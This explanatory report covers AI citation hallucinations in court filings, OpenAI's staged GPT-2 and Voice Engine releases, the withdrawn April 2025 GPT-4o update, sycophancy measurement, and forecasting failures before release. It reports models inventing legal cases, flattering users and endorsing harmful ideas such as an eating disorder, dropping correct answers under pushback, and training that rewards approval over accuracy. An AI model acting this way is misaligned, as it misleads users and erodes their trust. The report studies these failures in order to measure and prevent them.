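The model should guess in every row if there is no penalty, but with the penalty it should say "I don't know" at 60% and answer at 90%.

A three-point penalty for each fake case would still be too lenient for a court. The Flycatcher brief, with 46 cases that existed and 14 that did not, would score 46 − 42 = 4, slightly better than filing nothing. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty would be 9 points per fake and the brief would score −80. Judge Failla's view of the brief was closer to the second score.

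The scheme also needs a model whose confidence matches how often it is right. OpenAI's data show that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers. A model that is wrongly 95% sure of a citation would still give it, but the penalty would lower its score, which would at least give developers a reason to fix the problem.

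### How often current models do it

The newest models seem to invent far fewer references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, reported by *Nature*, in which researchers retested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 with prompts that had exposed faults in older ones. The latest models never or almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. UA.News gives no percentages, and the analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed. Maxim Topaz, who led the biomedical audit, cautioned that fabricated references have still increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

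Legal research tools had a worse record when researchers last measured them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a library of documents and passes what it finds to the model. The products have probably changed since the study, but the problem hasn't disappeared. In April 2026 a US appeals court dealt with errors from a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which also owns the legal research service Westlaw. Vaquill quotes the court as warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

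The two findings are compatible because the retested prompts checked whether a source existed, while a legal tool can also misdescribe a real case. A test of famous facts will also produce a much lower error rate than a test of obscure ones, even for the same model. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but when OpenAI's researchers asked one model for their lead author's birthday, it gave three wrong dates in three attempts, although they had told it to answer only if it knew.

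Search helps most with obscure facts, since the model can look up what it never learned. It helps less when it finds nothing useful and the model guesses anyway, or when the model makes a mistake in its reasoning.

Hallucination rates also depend on how researchers count unanswered questions. If a model gets 100 questions, answers 50 and gets 5 of those wrong, its rate is 5% of questions but 10% of answers. A second model that answers all 100 and gets 30 wrong has a rate of 30% by either measure, but it is more accurate overall, with 70 correct answers to the first model's 45. Anyone comparing two published rates needs to know what the questions were, whether the model could search, and what total the percentage is based on.

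### What a lawyer has to check

A lawyer who receives a citation from a model, or from a colleague who may have used one, has to make three checks:

- **The case exists.** The name, court, date and citation must all belong to the same decision. The name alone is not enough: ChatGPT's "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines" was a fake appeals court ruling with the name of a real Supreme Court case.
- **The quotation is in it.** The words must appear in the decision itself, since a model's summary can contain the same invention.
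- **The case supports the claim.** The lawyer has to read enough to know what the court decided, and whether later rulings have changed it.

Checking only whether cited cases exist would miss nearly half of the known errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, another company in the legal market, broke down 3,609 errors into fabricated cases (53%), misrepresentations of real cases (26%) and false quotations (20%). The true share of misrepresentations is probably higher, because an opponent can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real one to find out that it was misrepresented.

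Court rules are starting to spell out the duty. UNC Law Library describes an amendment requiring filers to verify that the authorities they rely on "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers already had to ensure their filings were accurate when Schwartz wrote his brief, so a new rule may help mainly by reminding people of the duty when they sign.

### Links and "I don't know" as guardrails

An ordinary program can look up each citation in a database of decisions and search the text for each quotation, without using a language model. By LawDistrict's figures, a program that did both perfectly would catch about 73% of the recorded errors. Linking each citation to the full decision also helps a person check quickly for the rest.

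Links are least effective against the remaining errors. A link to a real case shows that the case exists, but a busy reader may take this as proof that the case supports the claim. Opening the link helps only if the reader finds the relevant passage. A tool could reduce the work by linking to the exact paragraph and displaying it beside the claim, although a paragraph out of context can also mislead, for instance by setting out an argument that the court went on to reject.

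Abstention works earlier, by stopping the model from writing the citation at all. An answer like "I can't find a case that says this" would have helped Schwartz a great deal, since Avianca's lawyers pointed out that Mata had cited no existing authority for his claim that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. But that answer would have been unwelcome, and models have some tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To prevent misrepresentation as well, the model would have to cite a case only when it is confident about what the case decided, since it can be nearly certain that a case exists and still be wrong about the ruling.

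Software that only deletes fake citations could make matters worse. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers removed the invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup and did not accept it as a correction. A tool that removes a citation should therefore flag the sentence that relied on it, so the lawyer can find real support or remove the claim.

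## GPT-2 and Voice Engine, held back because their output seemed human

A program that looks up citations deals with false text after a model has written it. In February 2019 OpenAI tried to act earlier by holding back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could turn a headline into a plausible news article, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. In 2024 the company was similarly cautious about Voice Engine, a model that copies a person's voice.

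### Four releases in nine months

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, the usual measure of a model's size. In February OpenAI released a version with 124 million, about 8% of the full size, and kept back the larger versions and the training text. It had not yet announced a plan to work up to the full model. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI changed its position in May and began to call the process a "staged release".

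*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) is OpenAI's own account of the release. In May, OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters, along with sample text from all four sizes of the model, so that outsiders could train people and programs to recognise such text. It released the 774-million version in August with the first edition of the report, and the full model in November with an updated edition.

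*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the delay was meant to give OpenAI time to test the model for bias, others time to prepare for misuse, and society time to get used to such models. Because each version was downloadable, OpenAI controlled only the order and dates of release. It used each version's size as a stand-in for its danger.

### What OpenAI learned between the steps

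OpenAI gave a few research partners early access to the full model under a written agreement. Two of them, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The Cornell researchers later compared three sizes of the model, with 200 readers for each.

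| Version | Mean credibility, out of 10 | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

In its November announcement, OpenAI wrote that the small gain at the last step made it more inclined to release the full model. The survey was probably too small to show much about that step. Assuming individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the average ratings of two groups of 200 readers would have a standard error of √(2²/200 + 2²/200) = 0.2. The true gain could then be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, the top of which is nearly as large as the gain at the previous step.

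OpenAI's reasoning also depends on which earlier version the full model is compared with. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, the largest that OpenAI had made public before August. Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation over successive releases.

Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for several ideologies. This showed that extremists could do the same, but not that any had done so. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone.

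OpenAI also looked for misuse of the versions it had released. The security company Sophos (2019) quotes the November results, in which OpenAI reported seeing some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over information such as passwords), but no code, documentation or actual cases. OpenAI conceded that it "cannot be aware of all threats".

### What the lack of misuse shows

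OpenAI might have found so little misuse because it had overstated the danger, because delaying the release worked, or because people misused the model where nobody could see them.

If the delay worked, it did so by keeping the model from people who would have misused it. That is plausible for the first six months but hard to believe from August, because anyone could then download a version that readers found nearly as credible as the full one, and OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. If the delay prevented any harm after August, that harm would have depended on the full model's extra 0.19 points of credibility, or on some other advantage that the survey did not measure.

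If the delay prevented misuse, misuse should have increased once it ended. After OpenAI had released larger versions of GPT-2, IEEE Spectrum noted that there was still no reported case of a widely distributed fake news article written by the model. This is some evidence that the danger was overstated. The test was short, though, because within seven months of the November release OpenAI was offering outside developers a stronger model, GPT-3, and anyone who wanted machine-written text had less reason to use GPT-2.

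Hidden misuse is harder to rule out, because OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies. It could search online for suspicious text or for people discussing misuse, but a competent propagandist would not announce what they were doing, and the text was designed to look ordinary. The search was therefore much more likely to find careless misuse than careful misuse.

On balance, the record suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger of convincing fake news articles in 2019. Its experience with GPT-3 is relevant to the separate question of whether it overestimated the danger of machine-written text in general.

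### The misuse OpenAI found when it could look

OpenAI didn't release GPT-3's weights. From June 2020 it let selected developers and researchers use the model through an API, beginning with a small group. Because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company could see how people used it and revoke their access.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content, and for malware from Codex, its model for writing code. Many actors were doing other things, such as advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common, and it admits it was slower to act where it had no clear policy.

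OpenAI had also expected people to generate long misleading articles like those human propagandists had written, so it capped the length of the model's output. In a pilot study, the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to think that short content might be the greater risk, such as posts that draw attention to a misleading story somebody else wrote. If so, the Cornell ratings of news articles measured a kind of text that mattered less than OpenAI had supposed in 2019. Advertisements for a fake cure, for example, need to be cheap and plentiful, but they probably don't need to resemble New York Times articles.

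OpenAI found hundreds of cases of misuse with GPT-3 and none with GPT-2, but the counts aren't directly comparable. GPT-3 was a better model, and OpenAI now had records to search. It doesn't say how many users it had or estimate how many abusers it missed, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse. The contrast still weakens the GPT-2 finding, because when OpenAI could watch what people did with a model, it found misuse, much of it of kinds it hadn't been looking for.

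The experience also changed how OpenAI widened access. It had released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions. It instead gave more users access to GPT-3 while it could still change the model, and ended the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. People now generally use "staged release" to mean something like this.

### Rebuilt models and the charge of publicity

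Some researchers dismissed the original warning as a publicity stunt. One critic quoted by IEEE Spectrum called the research "perfectly ordinary" and complained of its outsize attention and budget. They may be right about the motive, but a precaution taken for publicity can still be useful. A more practical worry is that people who had never heard of a model will learn from a widely publicized warning how they might misuse it.

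The stronger criticism was that withholding the model didn't keep it from anyone determined. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, helped rebuild GPT-2 and released the result in August 2019. The computing cost about $50,000, according to Wikipedia's article on GPT-2. That would have put off a hobbyist or a small-time spammer but not a government, which was a more likely source of organised propaganda.

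Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own output. OpenAI had partly addressed this objection by publishing samples of text. Researchers could train a detector on the samples, but they needed the full model to calculate the probability it assigned to each word of a suspicious article, or to retrain it and see whether the detector still worked.

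Critics also argued that schoolchildren can fake a photograph with Photoshop, and society has coped because everyone knows that photographs can be fake. On this view, wide release protects people by making them familiar with machine-written text. Familiarity may make people more likely to question what they read, although the later experiments on human judgement found that regular chatbot users were not reliably better at recognising machine-written text.

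Defenders mostly valued the episode as practice. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called it "a useful experiment" that had revealed many details developers needed to get right. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay did little good because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent.

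Hugging Face, which builds tools for language models, also adopted staged release, as did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington for their model Grover. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, still doubted that OpenAI's case had warranted "all the fanfare". A norm of staged release is useful, but it was worth less in 2019 than it would be for a model that others could not rebuild within six months.

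One weakness of the precedent was that OpenAI chose the partners, the questions and the dates itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results, and the board could pick people who would try uses the developer hadn't thought of. The stages also have no agreed length. Solaiman observes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and a company under commercial pressure may not want to wait that long.

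### Copying a voice from 15 seconds of speech

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker is most likely to make for a given text. To copy a new voice, it needs 15 seconds of that person's speech and a transcript of it. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result is close to how the person would say the new text. OpenAI doesn't have to retrain the model for each speaker, so a scammer with access could copy a hundred voices almost as easily as one.

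OpenAI held back only one function of Voice Engine, the ability to supply a recording of another person's voice. The model had provided ChatGPT's spoken voice since September 2023, and since November 2023 any developer could pay to have it read text aloud in one of six preset voices, which OpenAI had based on recordings by professional actors.

OpenAI offered Voice Engine to a few partners and announced the trial on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*. Some partners used it for reading lessons and translated videos. Livox, which makes communication software for people with disabilities, gave non-speaking users natural voices that stayed the same across languages. Doctors at the health system Lifespan restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project.

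The partners had to get explicit, informed consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right, or let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio so it could trace recordings back to the model, and monitored how the partners used the model. The rules on consent and disclosure relied on the partners' promises, which OpenAI could enforce much more easily with a few known organisations than with millions of unknown users.

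OpenAI also set two conditions for wider release by anyone. The service should verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and it should keep a "no-go voice list" to block copies that sounded too much like prominent figures. OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. As with GPT-2, it argued that a delay would give others time to adapt. But the delay would help only if banks and governments used that time, which OpenAI could not make them do.

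### Cloning in late 2026

OpenAI moved slowly. All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool* reports that about a year after the announcement, the tool was still in preview, with no launch date. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to Custom Voices, which lets companies build a voice from a recording. OpenAI still limited it to "eligible customers", who had to apply through its sales staff.

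This was still the case in late October 2026. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the speaker records a fixed sentence of consent, and the customer uploads it with a voice sample of up to 60 seconds. The system rejects the request if the two voices don't match. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. OpenAI has therefore met its condition about verifying the speaker. The guide doesn't mention a no-go list, though OpenAI could run one without telling developers.

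OpenAI has been less restrictive with voices that don't copy anyone. Menow.fr's *OpenAI permet de créer une voix d'IA à partir d'une simple description* reports that on 16 October the company gave all API customers a tool that creates a voice from a written description. A customer can ask for a calm adult with an American accent, but the rules forbid asking for a named person's voice or a child's.

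Google and xAI have fewer restrictions on who may clone a voice. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) describes Google's service, released in September, and The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech* describes xAI's.

| Service | Recording needed | Check before copying | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Custom Voices | Up to 60 seconds | Fixed consent sentence, matched to the sample | Customers whom OpenAI approves |
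| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 30 seconds | Spoken consent, matched to the sample | Offered through Google's API and AI Studio |
| xAI Custom Voices | About a minute | Passphrase checked in real time, matched to the sample | Offered through xAI's console |

All three checks should stop someone who has only a recording of the victim talking about something else. xAI claims that its check makes it impossible to clone an existing recording or another person's voice. This seems too strong, because someone could in principle use a different cloning tool to produce the required words in the victim's voice and present the result as consent. OpenAI's published sentence would be easier to fake this way than a passphrase that must be read live. But an attacker who can do this already has a convincing clone, so they would gain only whatever extra quality the better service offered.

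### Do rivals make restraint pointless?

Voice-cloning tools were already cheap, easy to use and hard to trace when OpenAI announced its trial, according to TRT World's *'Voice Engine'*. Two months earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant admitted being behind the call, which did not require Voice Engine.

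Downloadable models further weaken the case for holding models back. In late 2023 Coqui, a small company, released XTTS-v2, which it advertised as able to copy a voice from a six-second clip. Coqui closed a few months later, but people who had downloaded the model could keep using it, with no consent check and nobody left to enforce the licence.

So by the time OpenAI announced that it was holding back Voice Engine, the decision had probably already failed to keep cloned voices out of circulation. The objection about rivals is stronger for Voice Engine than for GPT-2, which nobody else had when OpenAI first described it.

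The restraint may still have prevented some harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI turned away 1,000 would-be scammers and 950 of them did just as well with another tool. OpenAI would still have prevented whatever the other 50 would have done. Nobody seems to have measured the real numbers, which would depend on how much worse, more expensive or better guarded the alternatives were. By 2026 that gap looks small. The drawback of restraint is easier to see. People who had lost their voices, and whose doctors were not among the chosen partners, had to wait or go to another company.

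If every developer assumes that its rivals will sell a dangerous function anyway, they will all sell it, even if each would prefer that nobody did. Companies that host their models can still avoid this, since each can agree to add checks or withdraw a function if the others do. Google, xAI and OpenAI now all compare a speaker's recorded consent with the voice sample, much as OpenAI proposed in 2024. They may have copied the idea or had the same legal concerns. Such an agreement would not affect copies of XTTS-v2 that people run themselves.

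Restricting cloning also addresses only some kinds of voice fraud. A caller needs a specific voice to impersonate someone's son, but can pretend to work for a bank with any voice that sounds human. OpenAI has sold voices that read any text aloud since 2023. Against bank impersonation, rules on disclosure and monitoring of what the voices are used to say matter more than rules on cloning.

### What hosting allowed

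OpenAI could choose which GPT-2 file to publish next, whereas it could use the same Voice Engine model to sell six preset voices to everyone and offer cloning to a few partners. If it had published Voice Engine's weights, anyone could have cloned a voice from any recording, and OpenAI could not have insisted on a consent sentence, a limit of 20 voices or a watermark.

OpenAI can also step in during a conversation. *OpenAI launches three new voice models for developers* (Tarre, 2026) describes classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) that monitor sessions in the company's live voice service and can halt those that break its rules on harmful content. A fraud that sounds like an ordinary call from a bank may still get through, but OpenAI can revise the classifiers when it learns of a new trick, and the revision applies to every customer at once.

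Finally, a host can switch a model off, which can hurt honest users. Six Colors' *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (2026) reports that OpenAI will shut down three older text-to-speech models on 6 January 2027 as part of its "continuous upgrade process". These appear to include the models that first offered Voice Engine's preset voices in 2023. The site's writer, Jason Snell, had chosen one of the least advanced voices for his audio newsletter because it was among the few modern ones that didn't sometimes omit, rewrite or invent text. He has moved to a newer system from ElevenLabs, another voice company, and now has software transcribe each recording to check that it contains only his words.

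The change is harder on Listen Later, a service that reads saved articles aloud. Many of its customers are visually impaired, and some have listened to the same voice for years. If OpenAI had published the weights, Listen Later could have kept those voices, but anyone using them for fraud could have kept them too.

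## The GPT-4o update that was withdrawn in April 2025

A developer that hosts its model can also undo a release within days. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, because the new version flattered people and endorsed almost anything they proposed. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch, and the users who tried it had liked it.

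### From release to rollback

OpenAI published a short account that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

Users noticed the model's sycophancy. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating their hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI later conceded that the update had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

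OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday knew that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Such a change works quickly because it needs no retraining, but it leaves in place the tendencies the model learned in training. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the update for about five days, when ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

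The version that OpenAI restored dated from March and also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders received a stream of emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

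### How approval can reward agreement

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

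A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it. A person with a bad business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, and by the time the business fails nobody is asking them to rate the advice. As a rough sketch, suppose the total reward is

reward = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *a*

where *p* is the score from the primary signal, *a* the score for user approval, and *w* the weight on approval. Let a candid answer about the business plan score 0.8 on *p* and 0.5 on *a*, and a flattering one 0.6 and 0.9.

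| Weight on approval | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but they illustrate how harmless-looking changes can add up. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and each part of the April update had looked beneficial by itself. If *w* started at 0.1 and three changes each raised it by 0.1, training would still favour the candid answer with any one of the changes, but would favour flattery with all three.

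OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the CBS News report *These people turned to ChatGPT for information*, screenwriter Micky Small says her chats changed that April, around the time ChatGPT became able to draw on everything she had told it. The chatbot told her it was "absolutely sure" that a soulmate would meet her at a beach, but nobody came. Her recollection isn't enough to separate the effects of memory, the update and the previous version.

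Dropping user feedback altogether would be a poor solution, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Flattery can also sway paid raters. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators", and training on human ratings may also make wrong answers more convincing. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that other companies had the same problem.

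### What the checks before launch found

OpenAI's second account describes four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Staff talking to the model at length, informally called "vibe checks" | Some testers disliked the change in tone or felt that the model was slightly off |
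| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no warning |
| Small user trial (an A/B test) | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, compared with the existing version | Users seemed to like it |

None of these tests measured sycophancy as a condition of launch. OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but the company had not made their work part of the release process. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

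OpenAI then had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease, and it launched. It later called this "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned OpenAI about the update. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But according to The Decoder's summary of the Times report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone called the new version sycophantic and warned against releasing it, and management approved it anyway because users in the trial had come back more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* notes that the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, which makes its account hard to dismiss. A dedicated sycophancy test might have prevented the launch if OpenAI's account is right. But if the company already knew about the problem, as the Times reported,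 a test would have helped only if someone had the authority to act on the result despite the engagement figures.

### What flattering answers do to people's judgement

An experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, helps explain the trial's result. They asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict, such as excluding someone or making them uncomfortable, and to discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o that took their side, and the rest to one that disapproved of what they had done.

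Afterwards, participants who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

The effects on judgement were larger in two further experiments, with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of these included an apology or an admission of fault after a critical answer, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Neither a warm, friendly style nor being told that the answer came from an AI made a significant difference to how participants judged the dispute. An "AI-generated" label would therefore probably not have protected users from the April update.

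The comparison may overstate the harm of sycophancy because it had no neutral chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guiltier than they should. This matters most for the real conflicts, which the researchers chose to be ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes had an agreed verdict, but it came from Reddit. The experiments also measured what people intended to do right after reading the answers, and the researchers did not check whether they later made peace.

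Ordinary models were sycophantic without any such instructions. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025 and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, months before the update that caused the outcry.

### Why the trial could not reveal the fault

If OpenAI had run the chat experiment as an ordinary user trial, recording only ratings and willingness to return, the sycophantic chatbot would have won. An approval score can rise for two reasons:

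change in approval = effect of better answers + effect of more flattery

The trial measures only the total. A gain of 2 points could mean that the answers improved by 2 points, or that they got worse by 3 while flattery added 5. A trial with more users would measure the total more precisely but would not separate answer quality from flattery.

Asking users whether the answers seemed biased might not help either. Participants in the live chats called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about equally often whichever version they used. A better trial would measure agreement directly, for instance by asking the model the same question from each side of a quarrel and checking whether it backed both people. Developers can also look for such faults in advance by running past conversations through a new model.

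If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of its users for a week, about 5 million people would have had it instead of several hundred million. A slower rollout might also have revealed changes that take time, such as users growing tired of the praise or coming to depend on it. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

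But a slower rollout judged by the same numbers would probably have continued. Public complaints were an important part of what exposed the fault, and their number depends on how many people have the model. At an invented rate of one striking screenshot per 100,000 users, a trial with 10,000 users would most likely produce none, while 5 million users would produce about 50. A stage of that size could therefore have been enough to reveal the fault, if somebody at OpenAI read the complaints and could stop the next stage. Even then, OpenAI would not have seen users deciding not to apologize to someone, because that happens outside the chat.

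### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its trials, give more weight to expert testers and explain even small updates. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.

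By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy both in its own tests and in trials with real users. It had missed the problem in both in April. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the model's tests and risks at release, gives the main GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In the early trials, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

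This is weaker evidence that OpenAI would block a launch. GPT-5 did well on the new tests, so OpenAI did not have to choose between the test results and its users' approval. A model that users loved but that failed the sycophancy tests would be a better test of OpenAI's promise.

OpenAI also turned its work on emotional reliance into a formal test. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with an update on 3 October that reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. That is a large improvement by OpenAI's own measure, but it also means GPT-5 launched with many of these faults three months after the promises.

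It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever run the opt-in alpha phase. The company did let users choose among personalities, as it had promised in its first account, and The Decoder reports that it brought back a warmer tone in October. Warmth alone did little harm in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, though training a model to sound warm may also make it more agreeable. User approval still plays a role in GPT-5, where a program called a router decides which model answers each question. OpenAI trains the router partly on which responses users prefer and partly on measured correctness. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026.

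### Measuring sycophancy in late 2026

A developer that wants sycophancy to block a launch needs a number to block it with. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how easily 11 recent models change their answers. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of pushback from the user, and asked again. They then repeated the exchange without the pushback, because models sometimes change their minds anyway. The effect of the pushback is

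effect = share of answers changed with it − share changed without it

One set of tests used 240 short moral dilemmas. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of two kinds of pushback on four of the models.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
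| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, rank on one kind of pushback was almost unrelated to rank on the other. Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 5 on the first test but worse on the second, so which model a developer preferred would depend on the test if it used only one.

The averages also understate how much models defer to a stated opinion on difficult questions. On ten dilemmas where Sonnet 5's answers already varied between attempts, the stated opinion had an effect of 91.7 points. Users presumably most need an independent view in such cases.

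A model isn't always wrong to change its answer. In Huang and Zhang's tests with arithmetic problems, one model responded to pushback by redoing the calculation and correcting itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. A simple count of changed answers doesn't distinguish between the two.

Developers also publish their own scores. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for excessive, unprompted praise, agreement or apology. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, with roughly 4,000 investigations of each. The difference is hard to interpret without a margin of error. Huang and Zhang's tests give some outside support to the low score for Opus 5, since that model did not change its position on the moral dilemmas after pushback.

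A single line of pushback is still a mild test, because a model that keeps its answer after one objection may change it after the twentieth. Small's chat logs ran to hundreds of pages. The *SPINE* benchmark (2026) measures sycophancy under pressure sustained over many turns.

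## Forecasting failures before release and measuring them afterwards

Before launch, a developer can look for faults like those of the GPT-4o update by taking people's conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. OpenAI calls this method Deployment Simulation and introduced it in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details.

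Many safety tests use prompts written or picked because they are likely to cause trouble. These tests are good for finding out whether a model can fail at all, but they don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use. A model that fails on 10% of such prompts might fail in one ordinary conversation in a thousand or one in a million.

### The five steps

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent production traffic, meaning real conversations with a released model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
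2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody was tracking.
4. OpenAI fixes a written instruction for recognising each kind of fault. Another model, the grader, applies it to every reply, and the share of replies it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, the grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

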